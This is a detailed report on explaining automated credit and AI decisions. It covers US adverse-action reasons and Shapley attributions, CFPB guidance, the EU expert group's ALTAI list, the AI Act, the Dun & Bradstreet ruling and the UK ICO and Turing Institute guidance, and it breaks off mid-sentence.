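This is a feature attribution, with the comparison group as its baseline. For a score that simply adds up points, SHAP can give exactly the same numbers if the software uses the same comparison group and leaves the other factors unchanged when it replaces one factor with the group's values. Each factor then adds the same number of points regardless of the order in which the software adds the factors, so averaging over all the orders doesn't change the result.

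The CFPB dates the two methods to 1982, 35 years before SHAP, while Barocas and colleagues date the original commentary to 1985. American lenders were explaining scores by ranking their inputs long before the software existed, because credit law gave them a reason to. Applicants saw only the names of the factors, not the arithmetic.

### One refusal, two lists of reasons

Because the commentary accepts two baselines, it can accept two different answers. Consider an invented lender with a pass mark of 600 and this formula:

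$$\text{score} = 600 + 2 \times \text{years of history} - 1.5 \times \text{utilisation (\%)} - 20 \times \text{recent inquiries}$$

An applicant has 4 years of credit history, 60% utilisation (the share of her card limits she is using) and 3 recent inquiries. She scores 600 + 8 − 90 − 60 = 458, so the lender refuses her.

| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Contribution | Average of those just passing | Contribution |
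|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of history | 4 | 12 | −16 | 25 | −42 |
| Utilisation | 60% | 40% | −30 | 15% | −67.5 |
| Recent inquiries | 3 | 1 | −40 | 1 | −40 |
| Score | 458 | 544 | −86 | 607.5 | −149.5 |

Her biggest problem is inquiries when she is compared with all applicants, but utilisation when she is compared with those who just passed, and inquiries then come last. The contribution from inquiries is −40 in both comparisons because both groups average one inquiry. The other two contributions are larger in the second comparison because people who just passed have much longer credit histories and use much less of their credit than applicants overall.

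A lender that gives two reasons would name inquiries and utilisation under one method, and utilisation and length of history under the other. The commentary describes both methods and doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which one it used.

She is 142 points short. Having no recent inquiries would add 60 points and clearing her card balances would add 90, so neither would be enough alone, but together they would raise her score to 608. If she relied on a longer history instead, she would have to wait 71 years. Neither list includes this information, so she might reasonably take the leading reason as the thing to fix.

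### Reason codes from machine learning

Subtraction works because the formula gives each factor its own points. Lenders later adopted gradient-boosted trees, in which hundreds of small decision trees each correct the errors of the ones before. In these models, the effect of high utilisation can depend on the applicant's payment history, so high utilisation has no fixed number of points to compare with an average.

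The CFPB took up the problem in a blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, which Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020) dates to 7 July 2020. The CFPB said the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" that could suit AI, since a lender did not have to explain how a factor related to creditworthiness or choose its reasons from the sample forms. It also thought new tools for explaining complex decisions held great promise.

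But the Bureau acknowledged that lenders might not know how to apply the 1982 methods to current AI models. It wanted to explore that question, as well as how accurate explainability methods are and how to describe unfamiliar data or relationships between factors to consumers. It invited lenders to test answers under its innovation programmes, some of which offered legal protection. It had already given a no-action letter to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning in credit decisions.

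Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo published a detailed procedure in 2022. Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, used a method called Baseline Shapley, which works with any model. Their procedure has four steps, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as several measures of credit history.
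2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use the Shapley rule to divide the gap between the model's outputs for the applicant and for the reference profile among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The output is the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the predicted probability of default, so a higher value is worse for the applicant. Wells Fargo later applied to patent the procedure. Upstart and the software firms H2O.ai and Fiddler have also proposed tools for producing reasons, but Shanklin and colleagues found less detail about how those work. FinRegLab, a research organisation, has tested such tools.

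The bank still had to choose a baseline. Nair and colleagues discussed several, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant, but their illustration used a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval standard. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how she differs from people who barely qualified. These are good reasons to compare the applicant in the invented case above with someone who just passed, though the commentary also allows the other comparison.

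Even a lender that accepts this argument has to decide which just-passing applicants to compare with a refused applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov tested the effect of that choice on simulated credit records. They trained a boosted-tree model and compared each refused applicant with 50 people just on the passing side of the cutoff. Switching from 50 people drawn at random to the 50 whom the model's trees treated as most like the applicant changed the leading factor for 32% of refused applicants. The model's errors had a smaller effect. Replacing the trained model with the true formula for risk, which was known because the data were simulated, changed the leading factor for only about 7%.

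One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had recently been seriously late on an account and was using 53% of her card limit. The random group also averaged 53% utilisation, but only about half of its members had ever paid late. Compared with them, late payments contributed 1.87 to her log-odds and card borrowing −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but the group averaged only 27% utilisation. Compared with them, card borrowing contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was so large, so it isn't typical.

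The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the random comparison made the age of her credit file the second-largest reason against her. This happened because the simulated world included an unusual rule under which a young file reduces the risk from heavy borrowing, so it is not evidence that long histories are bad. But a notice that named only "length of credit history", as the commentary permits, would probably lead her to think her history was too short.

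An attribution also does not always show a lender how to word a reason. Sudjianto and Burakov treated card limit, balance and utilisation as one factor, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. When this factor contributes heavily to a refusal, the lender still has to choose whether to cite a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation in the notice.

### When two factors act together

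The Shapley rule splits a joint effect equally between the factors that produce it, which can leave both off a short list of reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Improvement if only this factor changes |
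|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But the applicant would gain most by reducing her utilisation, and if a card company had reported her balance wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check the balance.

The lender could rank factors by the right-hand column, but that fails in other cases. Suppose a model applies one penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley values needs to justify ranking reasons by their share of the score gap, since the regulation does not require that ranking and applicants may need something else. The shares add up to the gap,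 but the largest are not necessarily the "principal reasons" the law refers to.

### The Bureau's circulars and their withdrawal

By 2022 the CFPB had become stricter. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions made with complex algorithms. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons for Taking Adverse Action*, the Bureau said that ECOA applies equally whatever technology a creditor uses. A creditor may not use a black box if that means it "cannot provide the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal, and not understanding its own model is no excuse. A lender could still use a black box if it could get accurate reasons out of it, so the accuracy of its explanation method became a legal matter.

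The Bureau also added a banner to its 2020 blog post calling the post "an incomplete description" of the requirements and referring readers to the circular.

In September 2023 the CFPB addressed whether creditors using AI could rely on the "checklist of reasons" in the sample forms when none of those reasons accurately or specifically identified why they had refused someone. It later published the question and its answer in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarises the answer as no, in many circumstances. If a model had relied on something that the form did not list, the lender had to write in that reason.

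The Bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau said it would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was also cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think firms had relied on the guidance enough to justify keeping it. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

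The duty itself survived because the Bureau had withdrawn only its interpretation of ECOA and Regulation B, which did not change either of them. In April 2026 it did amend the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the main changes, which took effect on 21 July. The most prominent removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the new rule left the notice requirements alone, and that the official commentary they rely on still applies. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October.

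A lender that refuses an applicant in December 2026 must therefore still give her specific and accurate principal reasons, and can still choose them by either of the 1982 methods. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them and give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could then find a misreported card balance even if her notice mentioned only late payments and inquiries.

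## What did the EU expert group's guidelines and assessment list ask?

The European Commission's expert group wrote for every kind of AI system, including those that decide nothing about individual people, such as the automatic brakes in a car. American lenders, by contrast, had one kind of decision to explain, and credit law told them roughly what counted as a reason. In its trial list of 2019, the group asked developers whether they had looked for a simple model and whether they had access to the model's internal workings. It dropped both questions from the final list of 2020. The explainability section of that list asks only whether developers explained the system's decisions to users and whether they keep checking that users understand them.

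### The group and the principle of explicability

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. Some members worked for Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, and others for the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now. Another member, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of specific decisions.

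The group was asked to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments, according to its coordinator, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. It finished the guidelines in about nine months (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A first draft, published in December 2018, drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission.

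The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but give guidance only on the last two. They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three closely resemble long-familiar principles of medical ethics. Floridi and colleagues had proposed adding explicability for AI in a 2018 paper, and meant it to cover both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

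The expert group used the word in a similarly broad sense. It said organisations should make their processes transparent, be open about a system's capabilities and purpose, and explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group argued that someone without this information cannot properly contest a decision.

The group then conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output and "what combination of input factors contributed to that". This phrase is the closest the guidelines come to describing feature attribution, and they name neither LIME nor SHAP. Both tools were already public and could produce numbers for almost any model, so the group either did not have such tools in mind or did not consider their numbers an explanation. For black boxes it suggested other measures, such as keeping records, allowing audits and communicating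 openly about what the system can do. An organisation could therefore respect the principle, at least in some cases, without explaining individual outputs.

The group said that how much explicability a system needed depended on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. It had little concern about a bad shopping recommendation, but was worried about systems that help decide whether a prisoner gets parole.

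### Transparency as one of seven requirements

The group derived seven requirements from the four principles. They cover human control over AI, technical safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

Explicability became mainly a matter of transparency, which the group divided into traceability, explainability and communication.

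Traceability means documenting the data, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. A bank, for example, would keep the application data, the model version and the resulting score. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its capabilities and limitations are. A bank can do both thoroughly even if none of its staff can understand how the model produces its scores.

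In the guidelines, explainability covers both the technical workings of a system and the human decisions around it. People should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. The organisation should also be able to explain its design choices, why it deployed the system and how far the system influences the organisation's decisions. Where an AI system significantly affects someone's life, it should be possible to demand a suitable and timely explanation, adapted to the expertise of the person asking, such as a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

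The group accepted that a developer might have to trade some accuracy for explainability or the reverse, an assumption Cynthia Rudin disputes. It described explanation methods as a field of research and said that explaining neural networks was still an open challenge.

### The explainability questions of 2019 and 2020

The group attached a trial assessment list to the guidelines, with questions under each of the seven requirements. The final version, ALTAI, has the same seven headings and the same three parts under transparency, but the part on explainability changed a great deal.

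| Subject | Trial list, April 2019 | ALTAI, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining outputs | Did you ensure an explanation of the system's choices "that all users can understand"? | "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" |
| Understanding | Did you assess how far people can understand the system's decisions? | Do you "continuously survey" users on whether they understand the decisions? |
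| Choice of model | Did you try to use "the simplest and most interpretable model possible"? | No question |
| Internal workings | Did you assess whether you can examine interpretability after training, or have "access to the internal workflow of the model"? | No question |
| Training and test data | Did you assess whether you can analyse the data and update them? | No question under explainability |
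| Role in the organisation | Did you assess how far the system influences the organisation's decisions, why you deployed it there and what its business model is? | No question under explainability |

The question about the simplest model would have mattered most to a developer choosing a black box. A bank whose model combined a thousand decision trees would have had to record whether it had also tried a short scorecard. It could have answered no, since nothing in the list was compulsory, but it would have faced the question while it could still change the model. Under ALTAI, the same bank can choose the trees without considering an alternative and explain their decisions afterwards.

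The question about internal workings was weaker because its "or" meant that a developer with no access to the inside of a model could cite an examination done after training, which might have been a post-hoc explanation. Still, the question drew attention to the difference between looking inside a model and studying its outputs.

Other parts of ALTAI contain partial substitutes. Under traceability, the group asks whether developers can trace which data the system used for a decision and which model or rules led to it. A developer who logs the version of a neural network can answer yes without knowing what the network did with the data. Under accountability, the group asks whether independent third parties can audit the system. In the part on unfair bias, it asks whether developers used publicly available technical tools to improve their "understanding of the data, model and performance".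 Running SHAP would be a natural way to do this.

Both of the remaining explainability questions are about users. In the glossary, the group distinguished users from "subjects", the people a system affects. When a bank uses a model to assess loans, the loan officer is a user and the applicant is a subject. In its introduction to the explainability questions, the group said that organisations must, as far as possible, explain decisions to those directly and indirectly affected. But a bank that reads only the questions could answer both after training only its loan officers.

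The European group asked whether users had received an explanation and understood it, but not whether the explanation matched what the model did. The American credit rules, by contrast, require the reasons a lender states to be the factors it actually considered or scored. Surveying users could make explanations worse if it led a developer to replace a faithful but confusing explanation with a simpler, misleading one.

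### How the pilot changed the list

The pilot opened on 26 June 2019 and lasted just over five months. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The group gathered comments through questionnaires for technical and non-technical participants, fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, and the European AI Alliance, an online forum run by the Commission (DataEthics.eu, *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*).

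Participants wanted improvements in four areas: feasibility, content, structure and the list's relation to existing rules and best practices. In response, the group shortened the list and made the wording more consistent. It removed overlaps, separated legal obligations from recommendations and let users skip questions that did not apply to them. It also cut back on what AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* calls "qualified adjectives that are open to interpretation".

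These aims could explain why the group dropped the question about the simplest and most interpretable model, which relied on two such adjectives and was hard to answer without building several models. The group's summary gives no specific reason for dropping it or the question about internal workings, and doesn't mention attribution tools. Most likely, the group narrowed the explainability questions while trying to produce a list that busy organisations would finish.

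### ALTAI in use

A team led by Barry O'Sullivan at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork turned ALTAI into a web tool. Users choose from set answers or type text, and the tool produces a spider diagram scoring each of the seven requirements, plus a list of recommended steps. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, complain that the tool does not show users how much each question counts towards the scores, or what it does with typed answers.

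They found another gap at the start of the process. The group recommends that organisations assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they begin, but private companies rarely do this and ALTAI doesn't include such an assessment. A system that did badly on fundamental rights, or whose developer skipped the assessment, could still get a good result.

According to the web tool's instructions, AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI*, the scores and recommendations are confidential. The list was voluntary when it came out, and no certification scheme existed for companies to show that they had followed it (Inside Global Tech, *AI Update*, 2020). Companies therefore had little reason to exaggerate their answers, but no outsider would challenge a careless yes, whereas independent challenge had been the guiding principle of SR 11-7.

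*E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assuring AI ethics, criticises ALTAI's questions as mostly simple yes-or-no checks with no further guidance. A medical paper, *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, counts 63 questions and says that designers can't just answer yes or no, but have to justify why they chose one technical measure or safeguard over another. Using the list this way would make it much more searching, and closer to the group's stated aim of having organisations adapt it to their own sector. But it depends on people doing more than the questions require.

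Developers' experience has been mixed. Partners in SHAPES, a project that piloted AI-based technology, found the tool reliable and easy to use (*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*). Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues drew on their work with various AI teams and judged the list suitable as the core of an ethics assessment, provided organisations add other tools (*Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*). One of these researchers, Maria Bielikova, had been a member of the expert group.

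In the most detailed trial, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians. They wrote as if an invented supplier were developing SMIRK for a car maker. When SMIRK's radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, the system sends a camera image to a neural network, and if the network detects a pedestrian, the car brakes. A separate "safety cage" rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

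Most of the list suited SMIRK, but Borg and colleagues concluded they could disregard some of the questions on human agency and transparency. The list's questions are often written for AI systems that interact with a person, whereas SMIRK mostly exchanges signals with other parts of the car. The driver needs to know whether the system is ready to intervene and, after it brakes, that it did so because it had detected a pedestrian. The car maker, not the supplier, would design those messages.

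The engineers need to know more than the driver does. The main danger was braking for a pedestrian who wasn't there, which could cause a rear-end collision. Borg and colleagues planned to have only later versions of SMIRK store the camera images, radar data and outputs so that engineers could investigate such events. These records would serve traceability well. They would show which image the network had mistaken for a pedestrian, but not what in the image caused the mistake. Neither of ALTAI's explainability questions would prompt the engineers to find out.

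The expert group asked for explanations of decisions without saying what form they should take, so some users have decided for themselves what evidence is suitable. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* matches ALTAI's requirements with evidence that a developer could provide. For transparency, it lists logs of data and models, a model card (a short document describing a model's intended use and limits) and "per-case explanations".

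### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, criticized the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they appeared. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they used rhetoric to gloss over difficult problems, such as explainability. He counted four ethicists among the group's 52 members and said industry dominated it. He called the result ethics washing, meaning that companies were cultivating ethical debate to delay or prevent real regulation.

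Metzinger's main evidence was that the group had weakened its "red lines". He and a colleague had the job of listing uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that other members objected to calling anything non-negotiable. The published guidelines list these uses only as "critical concerns". Even so, he thought the compromise was the best document of its kind in the world.

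Part of the answer is in the guidelines, where the group wrote that it did not intend them to replace or discourage regulation. Smuha similarly presents them as one stage of a "continuous journey" towards a suitable system of governance for AI. In June 2019 the group recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, and the EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025, so voluntary ethics did not prevent legislation in this case. However, the Act does not cover military AI, so Metzinger's red line on weapons is still missing.

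His complaint about explainability is harder to answer. The group did admit that black boxes were an unsolved problem. But it never said how good an organisation's records or audits must be to make up for a decision that nobody can explain, and the final list is no more specific than the guidelines.

### The AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its preamble, which is not binding, refers to the group's seven requirements and describes transparency in terms of traceability, explainability and making people aware that they are dealing with AI. Two of the Act's articles turn parts of this idea of transparency into duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit scoring and recruitment.

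Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A recruitment tool might display an attribution next to each candidate's score, but the article doesn't prescribe a technique or require the provider to prefer an interpretable model.

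Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer makes certain decisions about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, except those that manage critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

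Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 13. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date appears to stand. But it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are among those postponed, so anyone relying on it in December 2026 could expect a dispute over whether it has any effect yet.

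Checklists have followed the Act too. The Spanish AI supervisory agency's guide to the transparency rules, AESIA's *Transparency guideline*, includes a self-assessment questionnaire.

### What the Court of Justice required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

People in the EU had a right to explanations of fully automated decisions before the AI Act. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the February 2025 judgment about the Austrian phone customer, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives them a "genuine right to an explanation". The court based this on Article 15, which is binding, so it did not need to rely on the recital that earlier scholars had argued over. It reasoned that people need an explanation because they cannot effectively contest a decision or put their point of view if they do not understand it. The expert group had defended explicability for much the same reason.

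The court held that a firm cannot satisfy this right by handing over the algorithm or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. As in ALTAI, the standard depends partly on whether people can understand the explanation. Unlike the ALTAI questions, the judgment also requires the explanation to match what the firm actually did, so an explanation that the customer finds clear would still fail if it misdescribed the scoring.

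A feature attribution could form part of such an explanation, but the court suggested saying how far different data would have changed the result, which was closer to a counterfactual. For example, the invented applicant scored 458 when the pass mark was 600. Her three recent inquiries had an attribution of −40 relative to the average applicant, so she would know that they counted against her. She would learn more from being told that with no recent inquiries she would have scored 518, and that the lender would still have refused her.

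Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a firm that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Member states cannot pass laws, as Austria had, that generally exclude access when it would endanger a trade secret.

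## What did the UK guidance tell organisations to do, step by step?

In May 2020, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute published guidance with 24 tick-boxes on choosing and explaining a model, two months before the European expert group reduced its explainability section to two questions. Some of the tick-boxes fit LIME and SHAP closely, and the surrounding text mentions both tools. But the two institutions also advised against black-box models for many decisions about people, and wanted organisations to admit that tools like these are incomplete.

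### From the 2017 review to the final text

Hall and Pesenti had recommended a framework covering AI processes and services as well as decisions. In its AI Sector Deal, the government asked only for guidance on explaining decisions, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*.

There was little research on what people wanted from such explanations, so the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute did their own, described in their *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019). In February 2019 the ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester held two citizens' juries. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear several days of evidence on a policy question before giving an opinion. In March the ICO and the Institute held three roundtables, one for data scientists, one for executives, and one for lawyers, consultants and data protection officers.

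The jury organisers picked 36 people from 451 applicants, 18 for Coventry and 18 for Manchester, and paid each £500 for five days. They tried to match the jurors to the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to a national survey in attitudes to automation. One expert witness argued for accurate AI and another for explainable AI. The jurors then chose between three hypothetical systems in each of four cases: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes.

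| Case | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender selection | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, nearly all the jurors gave up the explanation. A Coventry group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery: you need to know that you won, but not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors cared more about explanations in the other two cases because they wanted to be able to challenge a decision, learn from it and check that it was fair, as Hubbard (2019) reported in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*.

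With only 36 jurors, the exact numbers don't mean much. On job shortlisting, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. The choice was also artificial. The organisers knew that some experts deny that accuracy and explainability have to conflict, but they set the two against each other to find out how much jurors valued an explanation. A juror who voted for C in the stroke case would not give up 10 or 20 points of accuracy for an explanation, but might still have accepted one that didn't reduce accuracy.

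Jurors expected an AI system to explain a decision only where they would expect a person to, and they wanted a similar explanation. Some people at the roundtables wondered whether AI should meet a higher standard, since people are sometimes not fully truthful when they explain their own decisions. The industry participants were generally confident that they could explain AI decisions technically. They were more worried about the cost, revealing commercial secrets, and customers using explanations to exploit the system.

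The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute concluded that no single approach would suit every decision, and suggested a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from. Hubbard had expected them to consult on a draft in the summer of 2019 and publish the final version that autumn, but the draft did not come out until December, and the ICO took comments until 24 January 2020. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* (2019), the draft of the technical part, already included advice on using supplementary tools to explain black boxes. The final text, from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020), is dated 20 May and runs to more than 130 pages. It has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and senior managers, followed by five annexes.

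### The six types of explanation

The ICO and the Institute sorted explanations by what a person might want to know, then divided each type into process and outcome. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, while an outcome-based explanation deals with one decision. The table applies the definitions in the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* to someone who has been refused a loan.

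| Type | What the applicant learns | Process-based explanation | Outcome-based explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the lender refused her | How the lender made sure it could explain its model | Which factors led to this result, in everyday language |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable | Who was in charge at each stage of design and use | Whom to contact for a human review, and what happens next |
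| Data | What information the lender used | Where the training data came from and how staff checked them | Which data about her went into the decision |
| Fairness | Whether the lender treated her equitably | How the developers looked for bias and reduced it | Whether similar applicants got the same answer |
| Safety and performance | How far she can rely on the system | How the lender tested accuracy, security and robustness | Whether the system worked properly in her case, with its error rates |
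| Impact | What the decision means for her and for society | How the lender assessed and monitors the effects | The consequences of each possible result for her |

A feature attribution mainly helps with the outcome-based rationale. The ICO says an organisation may need to communicate which "features, interactions, and parameters were most significant", and LIME or SHAP can provide numbers for the features. For a full rationale, the organisation also has to explain the technical account in plain language and show how a statistical result applies to the affected person's circumstances. The other five types of explanation rely mostly on records, tests and named staff.

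### Tasks 1 and 2: choosing explanations and preparing data

The second part of the guidance sets out six tasks. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* allows organisations to change the order or make their own plan.

Task 1 is to decide which explanations matter most, before designing or buying a system. The ICO's *Task 1* puts rationale, the type for which attribution is most useful, and responsibility first in most cases. The other priorities depend on the setting. For a tool that filters job applications, the organisation should add a fairness explanation. The ICO's example is a model that has learned to link all-male schools with success in executive jobs, and so marks down applicants who are not men. For a tool that looks for cancer in scans, safety and performance come first, because the tool may fail unexpectedly on an unfamiliar image. A system that sorts complaints for a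 luxury retailer needs far less explanation than one that sorts patients in critical care. The organisation should always record what it chose and why.

In *Task 2*, which is about data, the ICO says that careful labelling can later provide part of the rationale. For instance, if radiologists have recorded why they labelled each training image as a tumour, doctors can refer to those reasons when they explain what the model learned. The ICO's checklist includes reducing bias, by techniques such as re-weighting the data or excluding certain features, and making clear who is responsible for collecting and preparing the data.

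### Task 3: when to use a black box

Task 3 covers building or buying the model and contains the most direct advice on interpretability in any of the four official documents. It has 24 tick-boxes, compared with three each for Tasks 1 and 4 and six for Task 6.

The ICO's *Task 3* makes the choice of model depend partly on the data. Organisations should prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes when they use social and demographic data, including measurements of people's behaviour, because these data can carry bias and discrimination into a model. They should do the same with "unconventional" data about people, such as phone sensor readings or social media posts. A lender that uses GPS locations to assess credit risk has to record what the locations are supposed to indicate about the applicant.

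Organisations have more room to use complex models with biological and physical data, for example to predict protein structure or help a vehicle navigate. Where lives are at stake, the ICO wants them to give safety and performance a lot of weight. The jurors made a similar division, wanting explanations for recruitment and criminal justice and accuracy for medicine. The ICO gives a different reason, the risk of discrimination, which it notes can also arise with biological data if the sample is unrepresentative.

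The ICO is particularly strict with lenders. It says that the standards for justifying credit decisions "largely dictate" fully transparent systems. A British lender that followed this advice would not normally have used a complex model for the decision, whereas in the United States, Wells Fargo's researchers were soon working on how to extract reasons from such models.

The ICO lists 11 broadly interpretable techniques, including logistic regression, decision trees and short lists of rules, but notes that a very deep tree or a regression with too many inputs can become hard to follow. It lists four kinds of black box: neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and other ensembles. Like Cynthia Rudin, it thinks well-prepared interpretable models can perform very well, so starting with a black box may waste effort. It accepts that black boxes are likely to be most effective for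 recognising speech or classifying images.

An organisation may use a black box on several conditions, but the tick-boxes are weaker than the text that explains them.

| Subject | Advice in the text | Tick-box |
|---|---|---|
| Social or demographic data | Prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes | "We have considered the need to choose a more interpretable model" |
| Risks of a black box | Use one only after thoroughly considering its impacts and risks in advance | "We have considered the risks and potential impacts of using it" |
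| Use and resources | Use one only if the team has determined that both support responsible use | The organisation has "determined" this |
| Explanation tools | Use a black box only if the tools explain it well enough for the setting | The organisation has "considered" which tools are appropriate |

A recruiter could consider an interpretable model, reject it in five minutes and truthfully tick the first box, despite having gone against the advice in the text. The ICO plainly states its preference for interpretable models in the full text, but someone who fills in only the checklist could miss it almost entirely.

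According to the ICO's research, banks and insurers used interpretable models for decisions about customers, but also trained opaque "challenger" models on the same data to compare the results or find useful combinations of inputs. The ICO accepts this if the organisation documents it. But if staff see the challenger's results while making decisions, the organisation should explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

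### Task 3: how to explain a black box

Once an organisation has chosen a black box, the ICO wants it to add supplementary explanation tools, and suggests fidelity as the main goal. Local explanations are a priority because the person affected wants to know about her own case. Global explanations are "just as important", partly because an organisation may need them to get the local explanations right.

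Three tick-boxes apply to the tools themselves. The organisation must be confident that they suit its application. It must have prioritised a close approximation of the logic behind the system's behaviour, both locally and globally. It must also recognise that the tools "will not give us a full picture of the opaque model", and have clearly told both the staff who use the system and the people it affects about this limitation. The last box is unusual because it requires an organisation to admit a weakness in its own explanation. A lender that printed SHAP values in a refusal letter with no caveat could not honestly tick it.

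Three more boxes cover what the combined tools should provide. The organisation should have included:

- a visualisation of how the model works;
- "an explanation of variable importance and interaction effects, both global and local";
- "counterfactual tools to explore alternative possibilities and actionable recourse for individual cases".

The middle item comes closest to a request for feature attribution. SHAP can supply the local and global importance of each variable, but interactions are harder. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation raised the risk only in combination. A list of SHAP values gives each an equal share, which a reader could mistake for two separate effects, so the lender needs more than this list to satisfy the whole item.

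One of the ICO's suggestions is the H-statistic, which measures how much of the joint effect of two inputs comes from their interaction. Let $PD_j$ be the model's average output as input *j* changes (its partial dependence), and let $PD_{jk}$ be the average output as *j* and *k* both change, with each function shifted so that its mean is zero. Then

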